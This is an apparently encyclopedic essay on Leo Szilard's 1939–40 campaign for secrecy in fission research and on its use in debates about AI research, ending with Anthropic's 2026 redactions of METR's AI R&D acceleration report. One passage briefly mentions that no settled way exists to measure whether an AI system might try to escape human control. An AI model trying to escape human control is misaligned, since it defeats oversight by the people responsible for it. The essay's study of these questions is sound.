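Bohr's warning about military experts proved correct for the Soviet Union. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British projects leaked within about two months to two years. By September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the main British report on the bomb. But Ord finds that German spies seem to have accomplished little. Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany during a war, so even a temporary secret could be worth keeping.

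John Cockcroft shared Fermi's doubts but was still among the British physicists who promised to support the pact. He wrote that he had thought it unlikely that anything useful would come of uranium in the next few years, but that in the circumstances physicists should not take any risks. Jungk dates the letter to mid-April, by which time Joliot had refused.

### Szilard's case for withholding anyway

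Szilard thought the others should keep quiet even if Joliot did not, because losing access to their results would eventually force him to join.

He made this argument around 19 March 1939. Less than three weeks later, the Paris group had counted the neutrons without Columbia's help. Their count was too high, but they did not know that, so they did not feel they needed Columbia's better estimate. Szilard could hardly have explained what that estimate would add without revealing it.

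Szilard was right that the group withholding its results would benefit from what the other group published. His own withheld paper on a graphite reactor, for example, drew on a French article. But while this helped Columbia, it put no pressure on Joliot to stop publishing.

A better argument for withholding alone is that a group's silence is useful, even if it changes nobody's mind, when no one else is about to publish the same result. In April 1939 Columbia could have kept very little from Germany by holding back its papers, because the French group was about to publish its count of the neutrons released per fission. Silence was more useful a year later, when Fermi measured how much carbon absorbs neutrons, because Paris had stopped publishing by then.

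Even then, Columbia was not the only possible source of a value for carbon. Ord says Szilard probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water by getting Fermi to withhold his value. But Ord notes in a footnote that the Germans apparently overlooked accurate Soviet measurements for graphite that had already been published. This weakens the case for Fermi's silence, since the Germans might have overlooked his paper too, though one by so eminent a physicist would have been harder to miss. It also means that when one group refuses to keep a discovery secret, others do not always learn of it.

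### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes another way secrecy can fail. Suppose several people who care only about the common good can each take a step that will affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result, and each acts on their own judgement. The step will be taken more often than it should, because only one of them has to underestimate the harm.

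Suppose publishing a result would be harmful, and each of five laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If they vote and obey the majority, at least three of them have to be wrong, and the chance falls to less than 1 per cent.

The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes discouraging people in this position from acting alone. Ord explains that voting, or following the middle estimate, works almost as well as the best statistical method. He applies this to the March 1939 meeting where Szilard and Teller outvoted Fermi, and concludes that Fermi avoided the curse by accepting the majority's decision.

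Fermi's concession was admirable but is a weak example, because he withdrew it within days, when he learned of the French paper. The result of the vote also depended on who voted. Eight people at Columbia and in Paris wrote the first papers on secondary neutrons. If all eight had voted in early April, Szilard would probably have lost by seven to one. Following the majority would then have required him to stop campaigning.

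Voting also corrects mistakes only if people make different ones. In 1939 nearly all these physicists thought a bomb would require tons of natural uranium, so they considered the danger remote. Asking more of them would have made the group more confident without changing its answer.

The theory also assumes that everyone is altruistic. Ord says that Fermi and Joliot had a clear conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. Joliot may have misjudged the danger, but he also had an incentive to publish that better judgement would not have removed.

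The German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a long review of chain reactions in the summer of 1939. According to Jungk, a physicist named Mattauch had attended the government's secret conference on uranium that April, promised to say nothing, and told Flügge about it the same evening. Flügge thought it extremely dangerous to hide a development with such political consequences from the world. He had made no promise himself, so he wrote the review and gave a newspaper interview.

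If this account is right, Flügge acted alone for what he took to be the common good, and he probably made things worse. His article seems to have helped persuade the German army to take uranium seriously. Jungk writes that it also alarmed physicists in America, who assumed the Nazis would not have let so much be published unless they knew much more. Jungk was writing after the war, so the account may make Flügge's motive look better than it was.

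*The Unilateralist's Curse* is more useful as a warning about how little it takes to end a secret than as an explanation of why Joliot refused. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity.

### Heisenberg's twelve people

According to Jungk, Heisenberg said that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented the building of atomic bombs by agreeing among themselves. Jungk gives no source for the remark and says only that Heisenberg made it "later". Heisenberg probably did say something like this. In November 1956 he sent Jungk a long list of corrections to Jungk's book, including one to the passage just before the remark, but did not object to the remark.

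Jungk took it very seriously. Heisenberg visited the United States that summer and met Fermi at the home of the physicist Samuel Goudsmit in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Jungk counted both men among the twelve and blamed them for not making a start, which he saw as a failure of political and moral imagination.

Heisenberg's own letters suggest there was little chance of his joining an agreement to prevent atomic weapons, because he was not thinking about them. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he wrote that he remembered the meeting well but did not remember Fermi mentioning uranium. He said he had not seriously considered that atomic weapons might play a part in the coming war, though he wondered whether he had repressed the thought out of fear. He also recalled saying in 1939 that the war would be over "long before the first atom bomb is built", according to the American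 Institute of Physics' *Fission research*.

Twelve people were also too few for an agreement to work. Joliot, Halban, Kowarski and Perrin were working on chain reactions in Paris, and Fermi, Szilard, Anderson and Zinn had done so at Columbia. In Germany, Harteck, Groth, Joos and Hanle had already approached the government, and Flügge was publishing his calculations. These thirteen do not include Heisenberg himself or anyone in Britain or the Soviet Union. By then British and German officials were also looking for uranium, and a promise among physicists would have given them no reason to stop.

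Szilard had asked physicists outside the dictatorships not to publish, but Heisenberg's agreement would have required physicists on both sides not to build a weapon. They would have found it much harder to trust one another. In February 1939 the American physicist Percy Bridgman had announced in the journal *Science* that he was closing his laboratory to scientists from totalitarian countries. In a statement that Jungk quotes, he argued that such a state could force its citizens to do anything that served its purposes. A German physicist might have made a sincere promise and then been forced to break it.

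Nobody could have checked what other scientists knew, either. In a passage quoted by Ord, Otto Frisch later explained that he and Peierls pursued the idea of a uranium-235 bomb in 1940 because it was reasonably obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too. As far as anyone has found, they had not, but Frisch could not have known that.

Heisenberg wrote to Jungk about his visit to Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in the autumn of 1941. As he remembered it, he asked whether all physicists might agree not to work on atomic bombs, and Bohr thought it hopeless. Heisenberg conceded that the Americans had a far better chance of making a bomb, so a promise by both sides to abstain would, to exaggerate a little, have favoured Hitler. He also warned that his memory might be wrong and that he could no longer give the exact words.

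In the same letter he gave a better argument that physicists had influence. If bombs had been impossible, he wrote, there would have been no problem, and if they had been easy to build, physicists could not have stopped them. Because a bomb was possible but enormously expensive, physicists could honestly advise their governments for or against building one. This fairly describes 1941, when the Germans had some idea of the effort involved, but not the summer of 1939. Physicists could also use this influence to promote a bomb, as the British did.

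There is some reason to be suspicious of Heisenberg's remark that twelve people of several nationalities could have prevented the bomb. If he was right, the Allied physicists who built it shared the blame with the Germans who had not. After the war, German scientists implied that they had never intended to build a nuclear weapon. This infuriated Goudsmit, who had led the scientific side of an Allied mission to investigate them, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. Heisenberg may have been sincere, but his remark is better evidence of regret than of what was possible in 1939.

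Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, was more realistic. After the war he said that it had not been enough for physicists to be a family. They might have needed to be an international order with the power to discipline its members, and he doubted that such an order was possible in modern science.

### Why secrecy held in 1940

The Breit committee had no such power, but its censorship held. Conditions had changed in several ways since the spring of 1939.

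| Condition | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that had to agree | Columbia and Paris above all, with others in four countries | Laboratories in the United States |
| Journals | American and some British help likely; no French journal approached | American editors agreed to send doubtful papers for review |
| Priority | Dated manuscripts, with no plan for publishing them | Dated manuscripts, with a promise to publish later |
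| Sponsors | A few refugees writing privately | A committee of the National Research Council |
| War | Europe still at peace | Germany defeating France |
| Ease of rediscovery | Weeks or months for a laboratory with a strong neutron source | Easy for some ideas, very hard for measurements on plutonium |

Better protection of priority probably explains little of the difference. Both plans used dated manuscripts. Breit's main improvement was to promise that the papers would eventually be published, but Anderson and Turner had agreed to hold theirs before he promised this.

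Secrecy achieved less when a result was easy to rediscover, but this probably did not affect whether physicists accepted secrecy. In the summer of 1940 they could not know which results German physicists would find for themselves and which they would get wrong. Turner's idea about uranium-238 was kept secret even though it was easier to rediscover than it looked.

The journals changed less between 1939 and 1940 than the table might suggest. The *Physical Review* was already willing to hold papers in 1939 if their authors asked. But it relied on authors to recognise the danger, whereas in 1940 an editor could send a paper to Breit even if its author saw none. The French could also publish in London or Paris in 1939, while nearly all the physicists Breit needed to stop wrote for American journals.

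The effects of the war and of the review can be partly separated. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley said he would have opposed Breit's plan six months earlier, when Europe was already at war, so Germany's victories apparently persuaded him. But his laboratory's letter on neptunium still appeared in June 1940. The war made physicists more willing to keep secrets, but they still needed Breit's reviewers to identify which papers were dangerous.

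It is harder to know how much the sponsors mattered. Jungk reports that the French, who cared about formalities, thought such an important proposal should have come from the American National Academy of Sciences. Weisskopf's cable reached Paris on 1 April, which made it look even more like a prank by a few individuals. A council of the National Academy did make the proposal in 1940, and American editors accepted it, but by then France was collapsing. No comparable body made such a proposal in peacetime, so we cannot tell how the French would have answered one.

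Szilard was still a refugee without a post when he persuaded Anderson and Turner that spring, so a sponsor evidently did not need standing to persuade individuals in wartime. Standing may have mattered more to the editors, most of whom had never met him.

Columbia is the closest comparison between 1939 and 1940, because Fermi wanted to publish both times and Pegram agreed with him only in 1939. By the spring of 1940, Europe was at war, the Paris group had stopped publishing, and the government was paying for the graphite. Any of these could have changed Pegram's mind about publishing the value for carbon, and because the war had caused the French silence, the effects of those two cannot be separated. Breit's committee cannot have influenced him, since it did not exist yet.

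American physicists kept quiet even though Soviet physicists continued to publish, which rules out the strictest version of Joliot's condition, that every laboratory in the world had to take part. The Americans probably did not see Soviet physicists as close rivals, so they worried less about losing credit for a particular result. In 1939, by contrast, Fermi and Joliot each knew that the other was working on the same measurement. A refusal seems to have done the most damage when it came from a group about to publish the same result.

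The two attempts were not independent, however, because Szilard and Wigner had convinced Breit that secrecy was necessary. The failure of their attempt may have contributed to his success.

### How historians judge the campaign

Weart ends his history by saying that scientists can censor themselves if the circumstances are deadly enough, and that "late may be far better than never". This seems right for fission, because the discovery came in stages and some of the most useful results came last. Later work on German graphite has weakened his best example, the value for carbon, but Seaborg's plutonium measurements support him better. Weart also thought the case was unique because it depended on an extraordinary coincidence between a dangerous discovery and the start of a great war, so it is a poor guide to whether scientists would do the same in peacetime.

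Katja Grace, who interviewed Wellerstein, was more cautious in her own study of Szilard, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published and summarised in *New report*. She concluded that his efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", but may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

"In expectation" means on average over everything that might have happened. Suppose publishing a result had a one in five chance of saving the Germans a year. Withholding it would then have delayed them by an average of about two and a half months, even if they turned out to be unable to use it. This is a sensible way to judge people who had to decide in 1940 without knowing the outcome, but these numbers are hypothetical and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones.

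Grace's conclusion also covers only Germany. A full account would include how secrecy hurt the Allies and how the missing papers helped convince Flerov that America was building a bomb. MIRI also undersells Szilard's effort by saying that it largely ended when Joliot refused. The best evidence that Szilard slowed Germany comes from papers that physicists withheld after that refusal.

Wellerstein cares more about the institutions that came out of the campaign than about particular papers. He told Grace that the self-censorship was Szilard's most important role, ahead of the patent and Einstein's letter. The first attempt failed, but it got physicists thinking about weapons and security and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers, which gradually gave way to military secrecy.

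Good evidence supports the early part of this sequence. Turner sent his letter to Szilard in May 1940 because, as Ord notes, Szilard already had a reputation for worrying about secrecy. If Szilard had given up after Joliot's refusal, Turner might have gone straight to the journal.

The later part is less convincing. Wellerstein himself says that if Roosevelt had not set up the uranium committee in 1939, another part of the government would have created something similar. Likewise, the army would surely have classified the bomb project in 1942 even if physicists had never censored themselves, so Szilard and Breit probably made the most difference in the two years before the army took over.

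Wellerstein says that the physicists expected the secrecy to be temporary, and that even the military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research, warned President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists, but the secrecy continued after the war.

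Ord credits the atomic scientists with significant foresight and some notable successes, but does not think their efforts clearly did good overall. His assessment covers much more than secrecy, including the race to build a bomb before Germany and the scientists' attempts to prevent a later arms race.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a more pessimistic conclusion from those later attempts. In a report reviewed by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, they argue that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". They cite Bohr, who in 1944 urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr watched. They also cite the petition Szilard organised in 1945 asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, which probably never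 reached him.

Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence have to understand the institutions they deal with. One reader replied that Bohr and Szilard had far more influence than most scientists and failed because the task was so hard. He pointed to cases where experts had succeeded, such as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Publication was a different kind of decision, because in 1939 and 1940 authors and editors could make it themselves. Burja and Lerangis's argument fits Columbia well, where Szilard could not persuade Fermi in either year and Pegram, the head of the department, settled the matter both times. But Anderson and Turner both withheld their papers because Szilard asked, although he had no authority over them.

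## How the case has been used in arguments about AI research

Some writers on artificial intelligence have examined Szilard's case because they expect AI researchers to face a choice like his. In 2015 MIRI, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published Katja Grace's study of him. People had been citing Szilard as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its risk. MIRI wanted to check whether that was true and whether the episode held lessons for AI.

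MIRI's announcement lists five conclusions, all about the 1930s and 1940s, so readers have to work out the lessons for AI themselves. By its account, Szilard forecast well but had a more mixed record at reducing the risk. For example, he and Einstein got Roosevelt's attention, but the uranium committee that Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

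Szilard's foresight was also of limited use. Every mechanism he proposed for a chain reaction before 1939 was wrong, so in 1935 he could not have told his colleagues which results to withhold. He could do that only after he heard of fission, two months before the French published. An AI researcher who correctly predicts a dangerous capability may likewise not know until very late which papers will lead to it.

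### Ord's lessons for new technologies

Toby Ord wrote his history of the bomb as a reference case for people developing AI, synthetic biology or nanotechnology. He began with the differences, noting that the world in 2022, when he published the history, was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons. He therefore hoped there would be no arms race. He also expected companies, and perhaps open academic projects, to take the place of competing national programmes. He advised readers to treat the history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map.

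Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that atomic weapons were feasible. He compares a government deciding whether to pursue a bomb to a bidder in an all-pay auction, who must pay even if he loses. Suppose a bomb would be worth 10 billion dollars to a government and cost 2 billion to develop. If officials put the chance of success at one in ten, they can expect only 1 billion in return and should not spend the money. If they learn that a bomb is certain to work, the expected return rises to 10 billion and the project is worth funding. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its programme straight after Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

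Secrecy can give information away, as it did to Flerov, and Ord gives another example from after the war. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products build up and absorb the neutrons a reactor needs. The army had meant to leave this sentence out and removed it from the second release. Within months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

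Ord uses Soviet spying on the wartime bomb projects to argue that AI researchers have to work on safety and capability together. Even if an AI developer matched the security of Los Alamos, he argues, its key ideas would probably leak as fast as the bomb projects' did, within about two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety work. He therefore rejects the suggestion, made by some people, that developers should make AI more powerful first and work on safety just before it reaches general intelligence.

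The Soviet case does not quite support Ord's argument. Despite its spies, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. Ord cites estimates that spying saved it one or two years. The Soviets learned many of the key ideas quickly, but they still had to find uranium and build an industry. A four-year lead would give an AI developer plenty of time for safety work. Ord's argument is stronger if rivals can quickly turn a leaked idea into a working AI system, but we cannot learn from the history of the bomb whether they can. His advice is still sensible, because a developer cannot know in advance how long its lead will last.

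Ord also admits that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help from communist sympathisers abroad. He suggests that a belief in open technology might encourage leaks about AI in the same way.

### A race against a rival who was not running

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, is more worried about what Szilard's fear of Germany led to. In July 2022, he and a co-author wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the "nonexistent Nazi bomb". They compared it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Belfield argues that in both cases well-meaning experts pushed their country to race an opponent they wrongly believed to be competing, and dangerous weapons arrived sooner as a result. He thinks the physicists may have brought the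 atomic bomb forward by a decade.

Belfield fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake. They might become convinced that a rival is about to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and back a crash programme to build it first. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Belfield put the equivalent share at roughly 84 billion dollars a year when he was writing.

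The German records largely support his argument. Belfield dates Germany's decision against a full bomb project to June 1942, and Ord dates the start of the major American effort to that September. But the fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, given the German army's early interest in fission. Belfield accepts that the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew.

It is less clear that Szilard himself did much to start the sprint. If MIRI is right about Roosevelt's committee, the letter Einstein signed did little to speed up the bomb. Frisch and Peierls, who also feared a German bomb, are better examples for Belfield, because the British work that followed their memorandum persuaded the Americans to commit themselves.

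Belfield's argument also points to a problem with secrecy. Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning what the Allies knew, but once both sides were working in secret, neither could easily see how little the other was doing. Belfield cites the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project after hearing late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

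Belfield recommends checking for evidence of a real race before joining one, for instance by watching whether a rival's leading researchers stop publishing. This test worked fairly well for Flerov and Peierls in the 1940s, though Peierls kept working on the bomb even after he found the German journals reassuring. Belfield has since said that he meant his two stories as a warning to check, not as proof of a general pattern.

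### Making AI research secret by law

Mark and Scher (2025) make more recent use of the case in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat laws restricting AI. Scher works at MIRI. One policy they examine would let federal agencies classify AI research, including research done outside government. They model it on the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research. They compare computer chips to fissile material and write that "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science."

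They introduce the idea with Szilard's campaign, but their history is shaky. They write that scientists feared a Nazi atomic weapon in "the decades leading to World War II", although Hitler took power only in 1933 and nobody knew of fission until the end of 1938. They also quote an older account of how Fermi's value for carbon might have changed the German effort, but the recent work on German graphite has weakened that claim.

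Mark and Scher's legal argument does not depend on any of this. American courts presume that an order not to publish, known as a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. To defend one, the government would have to show that the research posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think it would be easier to restrict the release of a finished AI model, because the First Amendment probably does not protect its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

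Turner's letter on uranium-238 shows how hard that standard is to meet. The United States was at peace in May 1940, and Turner himself saw no danger in the idea, so a government lawyer could hardly have called the threat immediate. Breit's committee never had to prove an immediate threat, because its censorship was voluntary. A law would bind people who refused to cooperate, as Joliot did, but it would be hardest to apply to early results, which are often the most useful to hold back.

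Mark and Scher also warn that federal agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Breit's voluntary scheme avoided such delays.

### What Anthropic withheld in 2026

AI companies already withhold results without any such law. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

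Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

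Anthropic had withheld less from some earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The November investigators saw far more, including data on how Anthropic trains its models, so there was more that a competitor could use.

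Anthropic decided what to withhold, and outsiders have to rely largely on METR to judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access much like an employee's and lets them report their conclusions.

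One difficulty is that experts can read the same evidence differently. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. The two also disagreed about an earlier assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. She pointed out that there is still no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

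Others have asked to see the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, but urged Congress to subpoena the full report. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

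Neither letter mentions the physicists of 1939. Szilard and Anthropic both wanted to avoid speeding up others' work, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, while Szilard was asking physicists to give up credit. White gave both commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers as reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, because both would lead the company to remove the same information. Byrne's second request, for a confidential copy, helps a little to distinguish the two reasons, since that copy would help competitors only if it leaked. Ord's history suggests that leaks are a real risk, but a parliamentary committee could reduce it by reading the report under supervision.

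Breit's committee drew its reviewers from several institutions and shared the held papers with physicists who could use them. Anthropic made the decision alone and wants to keep the information from the people best placed to use it. White's letter does not say when, if ever, the company will release it.

### How closely AI research resembles fission research

Unlike the laboratories of 1939, an AI company can profit from a method it never publishes. It needs no pact to keep such a method secret, and regulators and evaluators may have more trouble getting it to disclose evidence of danger. Academic AI researchers still need publications, so their situation is closer to the one Szilard faced.

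Outsiders also learn less from silence when it is normal. Flerov could learn something from the missing papers because American physicists had always published. A company that stops describing its training methods may have found something dangerous or may just be protecting a product. Outsiders learn more from METR's statement that important evidence is missing than they would from silence.

An agreement among AI developers would also have to include more groups than Szilard's pact, which depended mainly on Columbia and Paris. Four companies took part in METR's spring exercise alone, and the agreement would need at least those four. Each would have to trust three others instead of one, and if one held back a result, the other three might still find it.

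Szilard and Breit could use journals to control what was published. Anthropic and METR, however, publish on their own websites, where no journal editor can hold back their work. The company that owns the data can block publication, as Anthropic did, but an outside committee like Breit's would need every company's consent or a law to do the same.

The secrets differ in size. Szilard wanted to protect a few measurements, such as the number of neutrons per fission, which physicists could share in a single conversation. According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic showed METR data on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. A competitor would need much more information to copy Anthropic's methods than a German physicist would have needed to use Fermi's value for carbon. Large secrets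 can still leak, though. Ord reports an estimate that Soviet spies collected about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb.

Ord's point about feasibility applies here. Anthropic withheld much of the detail but allowed METR to publish the conclusion that AI was probably speeding up AI research a great deal. A competitor unsure whether to invest in automated research could learn that the investment was likely to be worthwhile. The largest companies probably learned little, since OpenAI, as Mowshowitz notes, had been saying similar things. Withholding the conclusion as well would have kept the public from learning about a risk that Anthropic itself calls serious.

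Nobody knows how quickly rivals will rediscover what Anthropic withheld. METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's research to between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier pace. If AI sped up every developer's research by as much, a result that would once have taken a rival a year would take about six months, with a range of about four to nine months. This is only a rough guide, because METR studied one company and well-specified tasks, and some of the redacted evidence may concern the methods that produced the speed-up.
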